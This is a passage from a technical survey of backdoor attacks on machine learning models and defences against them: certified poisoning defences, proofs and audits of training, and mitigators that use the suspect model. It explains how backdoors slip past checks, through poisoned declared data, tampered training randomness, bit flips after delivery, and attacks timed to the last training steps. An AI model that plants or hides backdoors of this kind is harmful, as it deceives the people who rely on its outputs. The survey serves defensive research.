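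*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) removes this condition for small triggers. It defines a procedure as (R, ρ)-robust at an input x if the answer stays the same whenever the attacker changes the training data by at most R and moves x by at most ρ. A defender can achieve this by combining partition voting with smoothing. The defender trains models on separate groups of the training data, queries them with noisy copies of the input, and certifies the label that comes up most often across all models and noisy copies.

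The two protections share one budget. Take 100 groups, σ = 0.5 and a label that comes up 99% of the time. With R altered training examples, the attacker fully controls a share r = R/100 of the models. For two labels, the theorem then certifies the answer as long as

(1 − r)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.01/(1 − r)) − ρ/σ) > ½

This gives the following largest trigger sizes:

| Altered training examples | Largest trigger covered |
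|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.58 |
| 49 | 0 |

The result is the ordinary smoothing radius when there is no poisoning, and roughly the ordinary limit for a vote of 99 to 1 when there is no trigger. The framework can also replace partition voting with DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence by capping its contribution to every training update and adding noise. The defender must then train many models to estimate how often each label comes up. Both versions reduce accuracy somewhat, and the experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

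In all this work, the defender runs the training. The certificates bound the effect of altered examples on a faithfully executed training procedure, so they guarantee nothing if Eve runs the training. She could deliver 100 models with the same backdoor, and all of them would vote for her client. A buyer would need evidence that the models were trained on separate groups of data.

### Proofs of training

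Cryptography can provide such evidence. The supplier first publishes commitments to the training data and the initial weights. A commitment is a short fingerprint that ties the supplier to one version of the data without revealing it. The supplier then trains the model and produces a proof that each update followed from the committed data and the previous weights.

The prover writes the whole computation as equations modulo a prime and convinces the verifier that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The verifier's random challenges expose a false claim except with negligible probability. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies this to fine-tuning, so a buyer can check every step without seeing the parameters or the data.

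Checking a proof takes at most seconds, but producing one is slow. *zkDL* (2023) needed less than a second per update for a simple network with 10 million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews proving times for current language models. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps takes almost three days, compared with about four minutes for the training. Much of the work comes from accounting for every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one step involves about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the prover has to handle one layer at a time to fit on a single processor.

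Some proofs need less computation because they cover less. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the supplier commits to the finished weights before an auditor picks test inputs, then proves the model's score on those inputs. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, however long the training lasted. Because the commitment comes first, Eve can't tailor the model to the test inputs. But this is still an accuracy test, and a model with a backdoor can pass it without a faked proof.

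### Proving that the random numbers were random

The Fourier-feature backdoor of 2022 is planted through the random numbers used in training, so a proof that the supplier ran the right code on the right data would not rule it out. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that verified training must also cover the random numbers, and they list three options: the buyer can supply them, the supplier can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly.

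The servers can generate randomness jointly with a coin-flipping protocol. Each server commits to a random string, then all of them reveal their strings, and the protocol combines them bit by bit. If at least one server chose its string at random and kept it secret until the others had committed, the combination is random, even if all the other servers work for Eve.

This still covers only a supplier who rents out computing power. The tax office hired Eve because it lacks the expertise to build a model, so it may be unable to specify the procedure she should follow. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider that case much harder and leave it open.

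### Audits that repeat some of the work

An auditor can repeat parts of the training and compare results, which takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof. The main practical difficulty is rounding: different processors add numbers in different orders and so get slightly different results. The auditor must therefore allow a margin of discrepancy, and an attacker can try to hide tampering within that margin.

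In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) have the auditor repeat every training step of a language model but update only the last layer or layers, which react strongly to poisoned batches. In tests on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the method exposed undeclared poison that made up as little as 10% of a batch.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks randomly chosen stretches of training. The owner publishes the starting model, dataset and training rules in advance, and the supplier commits to its saved checkpoints before learning which stretches a committee will repeat. The committee compares gradients, allowing for differences within a tolerance set by honest runs on different processors. None of the attacks tested succeeded, including one designed to stay within the tolerance. The guarantee assumes that most of the committee is honest and excludes attacks on the optimiser's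 stored state, which carries information from one step to the next.

In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's machine produces a signed record with a fingerprint of the weights at every step, and a random selection of steps is repeated. The record also lets a buyer ask whether the trainer used a particular example. In the practical version, the signatures come from a scrambled program on the trainer's own machine, and security depends on the assumption that the trainer cannot copy or alter that program.

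Xia and colleagues mention two other approaches. Secure hardware can verify a computation with little overhead, but the buyer has to trust the manufacturer. Alternatively, several suppliers can run the same training and resolve any disagreement step by step, which works if at least one of them is honest.

### Auditing a crowd of trainers

The audits that take the least work check only a small share of the training steps. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, July 2026) studies a model owner who hands out training steps one at a time to a community of outside trainers, some of them malicious. Honest updates gradually erase a backdoor, so the attackers have to plant it faster than the honest trainers remove it.

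Seddik and colleagues first modelled this contest without any checks. Suppose half the trainers are malicious, planting the backdoor takes ten malicious steps, and the planted backdoor survives five honest steps in a row but not six. In the long run, the backdoor is active 98.4% of the time if honest steps don't undo a partly planted backdoor, and 11% if a single honest step undoes it completely.

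They then trained a small image classifier with 100 trainers, 50 of them malicious. Without checks, the attack success rate was 99.5%. When the owner checked a random 10% of steps, the rate fell to 7.2%, with no loss of accuracy.

The checks catch few attacks directly. The simulated checker detects 90% of the malicious steps it examines, but it examines only 10% of them, so a malicious step has a 9% chance of being caught. Most of the protection comes from the penalty. Each time the owner catches a trainer, that trainer's weight falls by 20% when future trainers are selected. The owner catches about 45 malicious updates in the first 1,000 steps, almost one for each malicious trainer, so the attackers are selected less and less often.

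This depends on the attackers not knowing when training will end. In one version of the experiment, two malicious steps were enough to plant the backdoor. An attacker who knew they had the last two steps would have an 83% chance of escaping both checks, and no honest updates would follow. The 7.2% is also an average measured against one simple attack, not a bound on every strategy.

The methods that check training steps compare as follows:

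| Method | Steps checked | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| *VeriLoRA* | All, by cryptographic proof | About 1,000 times the training time |
| Seddik and colleagues, 2025 | All, but only the last layers | About 30% of the training cost |
| Liu and Sharma | A random selection, with a record of all | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Su and colleagues | Random stretches | 14.3% more computation |
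| Seddik and colleagues, 2026 | A random 10% | 2.8% more time |

### Why poisoned data passes

All these checks compare what the supplier did with what it declared. If the declared dataset already contains poisoned examples, training honestly on it will plant the backdoor and every check will pass. Seddik and colleagues (2025) state that a valid check of a training step fails to expose an attack if and only if the trainer truthfully declares the recipe. For example, Eve could add filings from her clients to the training set, all labelled "honest", and prove that she trained on exactly that set. The office could use the record kept by Liu and Sharma's method to confirm that she used those filings, but it would still have to recognise that the labels are false.

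Verification also does not cover changes made after the final weights are delivered. The buyer can check that the delivered file matches the supplier's last commitment, but Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that plant a backdoor later by flipping a single bit in the memory of the machine that runs the model.

Verified training reduces the problem of a dishonest supplier to one of dishonest data. If Eve's trigger rule entered only through the labels, the office could reconstruct it from enough labelled triggers, as Kaneko proved. The office could also agree with Eve on a partition-and-vote procedure and require a proof that she followed it. A few poisoned examples from outsiders then could not overturn a clear majority, even though Eve ran the training. But if Eve also supplies the dataset, she can poison more examples than the certificate covers.

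## What access to the suspect model can buy

A tax office that distrusts Eve can collect its own clean samples and relearn the model. A mitigator may use clean samples too, but it also has Eve's model. Using a mitigator makes sense only if her model lets the office use fewer clean samples or less computing time.

Learning theorists studied a closely related problem long before backdoors became a concern. They ask when a learner that can make membership queries, which are requests for the label of a chosen input, does better than one with only random examples. Their negative results apply to mitigators because a mitigator must also work when Eve is honest and delivers a model that is always right. Querying that model returns correct labels, so the mitigator is then a learner with membership queries.

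### Simulating the queries

In agnostic learning, the labels need not follow any function in the learner's class, and the learner's error has to be within ε of the error of the best function in the class. In 1994, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie conjectured that membership queries don't help. *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* (Feldman, 2009) proves the conjecture for algorithms that have to work under every distribution of inputs.

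Suppose the office has 50,000 clean filings and an algorithm that needs queries. It can run the algorithm as if these filings were the entire population:

1. If the algorithm asks for a random example, draw one from the 50,000.
2. If it queries one of the 50,000 filings, return that filing's label.
3. If it queries any other filing, return "honest".

The labels in step 3 are made up, but they belong to filings that never occur in this small population, so they don't affect any function's error. Since the algorithm works for every distribution, it must find a function that is nearly the best possible on the 50,000 filings. With enough filings, errors in the sample are close to errors in the full population, so the function is nearly the best there too.

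The number of filings needed grows as (d·log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε², where δ is the allowed probability of failure. In Feldman's theorem, d is the VC dimension of the class together with every function the algorithm might output. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues restate the theorem with d as the VC dimension of the class alone. That value may be too small if the algorithm can return functions outside the class.

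They conclude that no mitigator can work for all population distributions and still be substantially faster than relearning, which is one reason they prove theorems only for particular families. The argument limits how much time a mitigator can save, but not how many clean samples, because the simulation may need more samples than the original algorithm did. A mitigator might therefore still benefit an office that pays an auditor for every label.

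The argument also depends on allowing labels that don't fit the class. If the labels fit exactly and one-way functions exist, queries do help. The usual way to show this is to take a class that is hard to learn and encode a description of each function in its labels on a small, fixed set of inputs. Random examples almost never include these inputs, but a learner with queries can read the description. Feldman points out that this method fails in agnostic learning, where the labels that hold the description may be wrong. A mitigator can't rely on it either, because Eve can overwrite those few labels with almost no loss of accuracy.

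### Labels without structure

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also consider the extreme case in which every input's correct label is decided by an independent coin toss. Suppose a mitigator uses k clean samples and q queries to a model that is always right. Its best strategy is to store every label it sees in a lookup table and guess the rest. A learner without the model can fill an equally large table from about 2(k + q) clean samples, because on average at least half of them will have distinct inputs. A mitigator with 1,000 samples and 1,000 queries is therefore no more accurate than a learner with about 4,000 samples.

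The proof assumes that k and q are each at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs. Within that range, neither procedure is much use. If each input consists of 20 yes-or-no answers, the table holds at most 524,288 labels, and guessing the other 524,288 gives an overall error of about 25%.

### A rule that queries reveal

Queries are far more useful if the labels follow a parity rule and all inputs are equally likely. Suppose a filing has 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and its label depends on whether a secret subset of them contains an odd or even number of "yes" answers. If the labels are exact, slightly more than 1,000 random examples are usually enough to find the subset by solving linear equations.

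If auditors get 10% of the labels wrong at random, the chance that 1,000 examples are all correct is below one in 10⁴⁵, and a single wrong label can ruin the solution. Cryptographers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn a parity rule from such noisy examples. Known methods take only slightly less than exponential time, according to *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings* (2023), whereas algorithms that can make queries take polynomial time.

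With access to Eve's model, the office can pick a random filing, flip one answer, and query the model on both versions. The correct label changes if and only if that answer belongs to the secret subset. Each version on its own is a uniformly random filing, as self-correction requires. Suppose the model departs from the rule on 5% of filings, and so matches the auditors' noisy labels 86% of the time. Each comparison is then right at least 90% of the time. With 41 comparisons for each answer, or 82,000 queries in all, majority votes recover the entire subset with probability above 99.7%. Any equally accurate model would lead to the same subset, so the repaired model doesn't depend on which one Eve chose.

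The example assumes Eve has an advantage over the office. If nobody can efficiently learn the rule from noisy examples, she must have known the rule already, had far more computing power, or been able to get correct labels for inputs she chose.

Feldman proved that queries can help under a possibly weaker assumption, the existence of one-way functions. In his construction, each input has two parts, z and x, and the label is a secret parity of x XORed with a pseudorandom function of z. Random examples almost never repeat a value of z, so their labels look random. A learner with queries can find the parity by keeping z fixed and varying x. To predict labels for other values of z, the learner also needs the key of the pseudorandom function. Feldman therefore divides the inputs into sections, and the parity in each section encodes the keys for the earlier ones. The encoding covers nearly all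 inputs, so a learner can still recover it if many labels are wrong. A mitigator needs the same robustness against Eve's changes.

### Rules that depend on a few answers

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the more natural example of Boolean functions of degree at most log₂ n, where n is the number of answers. With 1,024 answers, this class includes every rule that depends on only ten of them and every decision tree of depth ten.

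The standard learner for this class estimates a coefficient for every set of up to ten answers, and there are more than 3 × 10²³ such sets. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly as n^(log n). Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time learner exists, even for rules that depend on log n answers. The Fourier mitigator takes polynomial time because it can find the sets that matter by querying the suspect model. Random examples don't allow such targeted comparisons, since two random filings almost never differ in just one answer.

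Access to the suspect model saves computing time, but not necessarily clean samples. About 790,000 exact clean labels are enough to identify the correct ten-answer rule with 99% confidence, if the office has time to search all the candidates. The mitigator's theorem requires a suspect model that is wrong on at most one filing in 36n², or about one in 38 million here. To confirm that with 99% confidence, the office would have to test the model on about 174 million clean filings and find no mistakes.

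That requirement is much stricter than necessary for exact yes-or-no labels. By the calculation used earlier for the majority rule, an error of one filing in 3,072 would not change the list of important sets, and about 14,000 clean filings would be enough to check it.

The advantage over learning remains partly conjectural. In *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, Lange and Qiao (2025) assume without proof that small parities are hard to learn from noisy examples. They also cite a proven lower bound, but it applies only to algorithms that use the examples to estimate averages. For rules that depend on k answers, such algorithms need time at least n to a power proportional to k.

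### Why the results are compatible

Feldman's simulation requires an algorithm that works for every distribution of inputs, while the parity method and the Fourier mitigator assume that all inputs are equally likely. If the office runs the parity method on its 50,000 filings, the version of a filing with one answer flipped is almost certainly not among them. The simulation then returns "honest" whether or not that answer matters, so the method gets no information about the subset. The lookup-table argument doesn't apply either, because it requires labels that carry no information about each other, and under a parity rule two labels can show whether an answer matters.

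The saving therefore depends on an assumption about the inputs, and the office would like to know when the assumption fails. Lange and Qiao study learners that may reject the data, but only if the inputs don't have the assumed distribution. If such a learner returns a function, that function must be nearly the best in the class. Lange and Qiao prove that for these learners, queries give at most a polynomial saving in time over learning from random examples.

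Their proof uses such a learner to build a tester that distinguishes labels following a rule in the class from labels set by coin tosses. In the simplest case, the tester makes up a random function, answers the learner's queries with it, and keeps only the examples whose labels agree with it. If the labels are coin tosses, the remaining inputs are still uniform, so the learner can't reject them and has to return a function, which predicts no better than chance. If the labels follow a rule, the remaining inputs are no longer uniform, and the learner either rejects them or predicts well. The tester can therefore distinguish the two cases, and a known method turns any such test into a learner that needs only random examples.

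This theorem doesn't cover mitigators, which don't have to match the best function in a class. But it is a reason to doubt that a mitigator could keep its full time advantage and also detect every failure of the assumption behind that advantage.

### What the code adds

A defender with the model's full description can answer its own queries, so white-box access is at least as useful as black-box access. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that white-box access might also get around Feldman's limit. The office could try to extend the simulation to white-box access by writing a program that looks up the labels of its 50,000 filings and presenting it as the suspect model. But an algorithm that reads code could return this program, which labels those filings perfectly but is useless elsewhere. The proof therefore doesn't limit white-box mitigation.

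The decision-tree defence of Christiano and colleagues is the clearest known case where reading the code helps. It is much faster than learning the tree through queries, but it detects triggers and doesn't produce a canonical model.

The obfuscation theorem shows that white-box access is not enough for every task. Suppose an efficient, secure mitigator could read the suspect circuit's code, and worked whenever inputs were uniform and some polynomial-size circuit gave the correct labels. In the theorem's attack, let the original circuit define the correct labels. The backdoored circuit is wrong only on the trigger, so the defender can use it to label random inputs and treat the results as clean samples. Because the mitigator is secure, it would give nearly the same answers for both circuits. If the repaired model had an error of 1%, its answer on a random trigger would be right about 99% of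 the time, and the defender could recognise the trigger by comparing this answer with the suspect circuit's. The theorem rules that out, so no such mitigator exists if the theorem's cryptographic assumptions hold.

| | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be possible | Secure mitigation for Fourier-heavy, linear and polynomial labels, with uniform inputs | Everything in the black-box column; detecting triggers in decision trees with one evaluation |
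| Known to be impossible | Mitigation for every distribution that is much faster than relearning; an advantage over relearning for labels without structure | Efficient mitigation for all polynomial-size circuits, under cryptographic assumptions |
| Open | Which property of the population is both necessary and sufficient | Whether reading the code allows secure mitigation for more tasks |

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat the model as a black box in all their mitigators and leave open whether access to its representation could help. They suggest assuming that the model belongs to a known class, such as neural networks with a particular architecture, or using its weights to find more sophisticated forms of random self-reducibility. An office that has the model file can check the architecture, so the first assumption would not require trusting Eve. But large neural networks are about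 as expressive as circuits, so restricting the model to some general architecture would probably not be enough to avoid the obfuscation result.

### Whether real data has the structure

The existing mitigators need structure in both the inputs and the labels, and most real tasks have neither in the required form. For example, a uniformly random grid of pixels looks like static. A model trained on photographs may label them very accurately but label static arbitrarily, so querying it on static doesn't help a mitigator.

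A defender who knows that the labels follow a simple rule often has the resources to relearn it. The functions of degree log n are an exception, because their structure is known but they still seem hard to learn. However, organisations buy models mainly for tasks such as interpreting images and language, for which nobody knows a simple rule.

In the April 2026 MIT lecture, Vafa and colleagues list a related open question: "Is natural language randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way?" If it were, a defender could work out the answer to a prompt from the model's answers to several others, each of which would look like a random ordinary prompt. This is already possible for some narrow tasks. For example, a question about the remainder of 100 after division by 7 can be split into two questions about random numbers. No comparable method is known for summarising a contract or judging whether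 an email is fraudulent.

Paraphrasing the prompt doesn't achieve this, because every paraphrase keeps the meaning. Suppose one prompt in a million mentions a certain company, and Eve wants the model to give bad answers about it. She can corrupt the answers to all of them while lowering the model's accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. A defender who asks the same question in 100 different ways will get 100 corrupted answers. Paraphrasing may still help if the trigger is an exact phrase.

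However, the queries don't have to be perfectly random. Suppose no prompt is more than C times as likely to appear as a query as it is in ordinary use. A model that is wrong on a fraction ε of ordinary prompts is then wrong on each query with probability at most Cε. If the defender needs c correct answers to reconstruct one label, a majority vote over repeated attempts works as long as cCε is below one half. With ε = 0.1% and c = 5, C can be almost 100. For paraphrases about the company, C is at least a million. A useful method for language would have to hide most of what a prompt is about and still recover the answer.

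Vafa and colleagues also ask whether self-correction could be combined with randomised smoothing, which needs less structure in the task but fails if Eve corrupts everything near an input.

### Removal methods for language models

No one appears to have proven that clean-model mitigation extends to neural networks or language models in general. Recent work on language models instead tests removal methods against known attacks. For example, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits a model's weights to remove a direction associated with the backdoor, and tests this only on published attacks.

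*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a defense for models that generate text by filling in masked words. The method searches for the trigger, then uses the trigger it finds to retrain the model on 512 ordinary prompts. The model itself serves as the teacher, so the method needs neither correct answers nor a clean reference model. Across twelve combinations of attack and model, the average attack success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.01, while the average quality score went from 3.57 to 3.56.

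An attacker can try to hide the trigger by making the model's initial predictions similar with and without it. In one tested setting, this reduced the attack's success rate from 0.82 to 0.06, so hiding the trigger removed most of the backdoor's effect. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one evasion strategy.

The method also fails to meet the clean-model definition, which requires that the repaired model not depend on Eve's choice. The suspect model acts as the teacher, so two equally accurate suspect models can lead to different repaired models. The retraining also relies on finding the trigger, so it offers no assurance against a backdoor that the search misses.

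## Who picks the input, and which answer counts as right

Eve might build her model around one client whose filing she already knows, or she might have to help whoever comes to her later, with a filing she did not choose. The clean-model definition covers both cases, while defendability covers only the second. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues list this difference among five between the two definitions. The others concern noise in the labels, clean samples, access to the model's code, and whether the defender has to find the exact answer or only one that the attacker could not influence.

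### A chosen input or a random one

In the clean-model definition, the attacker chooses the input but has no control over the population distribution. In defendability, the attacker chooses the distribution, and the input is drawn at random.

Defendability therefore measures the defender's confidence as an average over randomly drawn triggers, where the attacker picks the most damaging backdoored function for each trigger. A defender with 99% confidence may fail every time on 2% of filings, since only half of the games involve a trigger. If Eve could choose her clients, she would choose those whose filings are in that 2%. Cutoff security rules out such a group because it limits the chance of failure for every input separately.

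The clean-model definition suits a supplier who wants to protect or harm one known person. It also suits any attacker who can send the model any query, because that attacker can pick the input. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes a common case, in which the attacker trains the model, loses all control over it on release, and can then only send it queries.

Defendability suits cases where the attacker has to work with an input that somebody else produced. Suppose a hospital technician can alter a diagnostic model and wants a wrong result for a patient whose scan already exists. If the technician picked the patient for reasons unrelated to the scan, the scan is close to a random draw. Defendability fits less well when an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign. The attacker doesn't control the photograph a passing car takes, but a photograph with the sticker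 in it is not a random draw from ordinary photographs.

Letting the attacker choose the distribution is realistic when attackers supply much of the input. Spammers write a large share of the messages a spam filter receives, so its owner can't assume that attackers didn't influence the distribution. The general theorem of Christiano and colleagues holds for every distribution, but their fast defence for decision trees requires uniform inputs.

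### Noisy labels and clean samples

Defendability assumes that some function in the class matches every label exactly. This is natural in the game, where the labels are the original model's own outputs, and it suits a user who suspects that someone tampered with a working model and wants the original's answers back. The assumption doesn't suit fraud screening, because two identical filings may deserve different labels. Such a filing has no single true label but can still have a canonical one, and the clean-model definition allows for this noise.

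The defender in the game needs no clean samples, because it only has to match the original model, but someone using a mitigator needs some, at least to check the suspect model's accuracy. Practical work usually assumes that clean samples are available. *MBTSAD* (2025), a method for removing backdoors from language models, assumes that the defender has a small clean dataset for the task but not the full training set. It also assumes that the defender can't get clean original weights if someone has pruned the model or changed its architecture. Abad and colleagues assume a trusted set of clean examples in every threat model they describe.

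*Lie Detector* (2025) considers an outside verifier who sees neither the training data nor the training process and can't count on having a clean model for comparison. The two formal definitions don't give the defender any of these either. But *Lie Detector* assumes that the attacker doesn't know how the verifier detects backdoors. This assumption excludes adaptive attackers from the analysis, although the paper says it makes the method robust against them. Both formal definitions cover an attacker who knows the defender's procedure.

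### What the defender can inspect

Under defendability, the defender gets the model's full description, which suits someone who has downloaded the weights. The mitigators of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues only need to query the model, so they could also work when its owner keeps the weights secret.

The proofs assume that the supplier fixed the function before the mitigator chose its queries. A supplier who runs the model on its own server could see the queries arrive and change the answers in response, and then the guarantee no longer applies. An office that wants the guarantee should run the model on a machine that Eve can't reach, even if the office never looks at the weights.

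Papers also define "white-box" differently. For Abad and colleagues, white-box access includes the weights, the training data and the training procedure. They would call the defender in the game "gray-box", because it has the model but not the training data.

### The exact answer or a canonical one

Christiano and colleagues point out that, with yes-or-no labels, recognising a trigger is the same task as predicting the original function's label. Defendability therefore requires an exact answer, whereas the clean-model definition requires only that the answer would have been essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker had supplied.

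An exact answer takes more information than a canonical one, which only has to stay the same. Suppose the correct labels could follow either of two rules, and the suspect model is accurate enough under both. If the rules disagree about a client's filing, a mitigator that relies on the model alone can't be right under both, however much computing power it has, though it could still give a canonical answer.

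This conflict can't arise for some families of rules. Two different yes-or-no rules that each depend on at most three answers disagree on at least one filing in eight, if all filings are equally likely. So a model can be wrong on less than one filing in 16 under only one such rule. Two different quadratic polynomials modulo 101 agree on at most two inputs in 101. This is why the correct label could be recovered at every input in the earlier examples with the majority rule and arithmetic modulo 101. Polynomials over the real numbers can be much harder to tell apart.

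### Two polynomials on a ball

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues demonstrate this with inputs that have n numerical features and are uniformly distributed over a ball of radius 1. The correct labels follow one of two polynomials of degree at most d, where d is even:

h₀(x) = 0

h₁(x) = (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2)

Here ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. At the centre itself, h₀ is 0 and h₁ is 1.

If n = 10,000 and d = 4, then h₁(x) = (1 − ‖x‖²)². The two polynomials differ by 0.0001 or more only where ‖x‖² is at most 0.99. That region is a smaller ball with 0.99^5,000 of the unit ball's volume, or about 1.5 × 10⁻²². Nearly all of the volume lies close to the surface, so the polynomials differ by less than 0.00000002 on half of all inputs.

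Suppose the suspect model returns 0 on every input. It is accurate to within 0.0001 on almost all inputs, whichever polynomial is correct. A mitigator that can only query the model receives only zeros, so its answer at the centre has the same distribution in both cases. If the answer must be less than 0.5 from the correct value, no number is acceptable in both cases, and the mitigator must fail at least half the time in one of them.

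A mitigator that has to find the true answer therefore can't guarantee a margin of 0.5 or less here, although the suspect model is accurate to within 0.0001. The margin has to grow by a factor of at least 5,000. In general, the factor is at least n^(d/4)/2, which is 50 million for d = 8.

The polynomial mitigator described earlier tolerates larger errors on up to 1/(20d) of inputs, or 1.25% for d = 4. On the other 98.75%, the two polynomials differ by less than 7.7 × 10⁻⁷, so by that standard the same example gives a factor of about 650,000. The factor in the mitigator's proof is about 10²⁹. Some growth is unavoidable, but the minimum could be anywhere between these two factors.

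Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that clean samples don't solve the problem. The labels may be up to 0.0001 away from the correct polynomial, so they can be 0 almost everywhere even if h₁ is correct. Only a sample from the inner ball would reveal the difference, and a million samples have about a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of including one.

### Giving up one requirement or the other

The two polynomials are a problem only because someone can choose the centre as the input. Christiano and colleagues suggest a version of their game for numerical labels where the backdoored function must differ from the original by at least 1 on the trigger, while the average squared difference stays below ε. For h₀ and h₁, the average squared difference is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the only possible trigger is the centre, and a random draw has zero probability of hitting it exactly.

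Defendability can require an exact answer because the input is random. The clean-model definition lets the attacker pick the input and accepts a canonical answer. A definition that required an exact answer on inputs the attacker picks would be stronger, but for real-valued polynomials it conflicts with the lower bound.

The lower bound doesn't apply to canonical answers. The defender could declare the zero function canonical in both cases, since it is accurate in both. So far, the local mitigators have instead used the linear or polynomial rule itself as the canonical function. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that their polynomial mitigator also meets the stricter standard when the labels stay within the tolerance everywhere. The lower bound doesn't settle whether a less demanding canonical function would let errors grow more slowly.

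One of the detectors for the game, which samples a function near the suspect one, already comes close to giving canonical answers. Christiano and colleagues stress that its limit on the attacker's influence, a factor of 1.22 in the earlier example, holds for every input, even one the attacker chose. If a function sampled near the original would flag a client's filing 40% of the time, one sampled near the backdoored function would flag it between 33% and 49% of the time. This influence is much too large to count as negligible. The proof needs a random trigger only to show that the answer is usually correct.

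### When the canonical answer is wrong

The clean-model definition can count a mitigator as successful even when the canonical answer is wrong on the one input that matters. Suppose h₁ is correct and the defender has made the zero function canonical. For every accurate supplier, the mitigator then always answers 0 at the centre, where the correct answer is 1.

Consistency also makes the error harder to notice. If the tax office bought models from two suppliers, an auditor could review any filing on which the models disagreed. After secure mitigation, the two models will usually agree even where both are wrong, so the office loses that warning sign.

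Vafa and colleagues write that under their version of the definition, the adversary "cannot reliably induce failure on even a single target datapoint". This is true if failure means giving a different answer than clean data would have produced, but not if it means giving a wrong label, because an attacker can still exploit the canonical models' own mistakes, as with the farming deduction.

The defender can look for some of these mistakes. For example, a hospital can collect confirmed cases of a rare disease and test the repaired model on them separately. But this works only for weaknesses someone has thought of.

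Defendability doesn't remove this worry, because the attacker also chooses the original function. If Eve builds her whitelist into the original model, the defender wins the game by accepting her clients' filings. A secure mitigator would remove the whitelist, unless the canonical models make the same mistakes. The canonical answer is therefore the better standard for a buyer who has never had a trustworthy version of the model, despite its weakness on rare inputs. A user who trusts the original and fears later tampering has more reason to want the original's exact answer.

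### The definitions side by side

The results below don't contradict each other, because an attack that defeats one kind of defence may fail against another. Kaneko sorts earlier attacks by the property their designers claim, such as evading particular detectors, persisting through further training, or being undetectable. The 2022 backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, for example, are undetectable but can sometimes be removed.

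| Standard | What the attacker chooses | What the defender sees | What the defender must output | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low attack success rate | An attack from a known list | Usually the weights and some clean samples | A model that resists the attack and stays accurate | Nothing beyond the attacks tested |
| Detection of a backdoored model | How to produce the model | Answers to queries, or all the weights | A verdict on the whole model | Impossible with queries alone for any training procedure, and with the weights for some kinds of model, under cryptographic assumptions |
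| Clean model, total variation security | Any accurate model, and the input | Answers to queries, clean samples | A whole model, distributed almost like a canonical one | Possible for Fourier-heavy labels and uniform inputs; impossible for all distributions at much less than the cost of relearning |
| Clean model, cutoff security | Any accurate model, and the input | Answers to queries; clean samples in some versions | A label within a margin of the canonical one | Possible for nearly linear or polynomial labels and uniform inputs; large error growth unavoidable if the label must be the true polynomial's |
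| Clean model, simulator version | Any accurate model, and the input | Answers to queries, clean samples | A label that clean data alone could have produced | Possible for polynomials modulo a prime |
| Defendability | The distribution and original function, then the backdoored function once chance has drawn the trigger | The model's full description, and random inputs that the model itself labels | Accept or reject one input | Possible with unlimited time if ε is small compared with 1/VC dimension; possible efficiently for learnable classes; impossible efficiently for polynomial-size circuits, under cryptographic assumptions |
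| Recovery of the trigger rule | A rule that enters training only through labels | The weights, and labelled triggers and non-triggers | An approximate copy of the rule | Possible for every rule that such poisoning can install, with as many examples as the attacker used |
| Randomised smoothing | Any model, and a small change to the input | Answers to queries | A label that stays constant within a certain radius | Possible for any model, but the constant label may be the attacker's |
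| Certified poisoning defence | A limited number of training examples | The training data, and control of training | The same prediction as without the tampering | Possible by partition and vote; some average error unavoidable for any learner |
| Verified training | Everything the supplier does, including the declared data | Commitments and a proof | A decision on whether the supplier followed the declared procedure | Possible at high cost; no protection against poison in the declared data |
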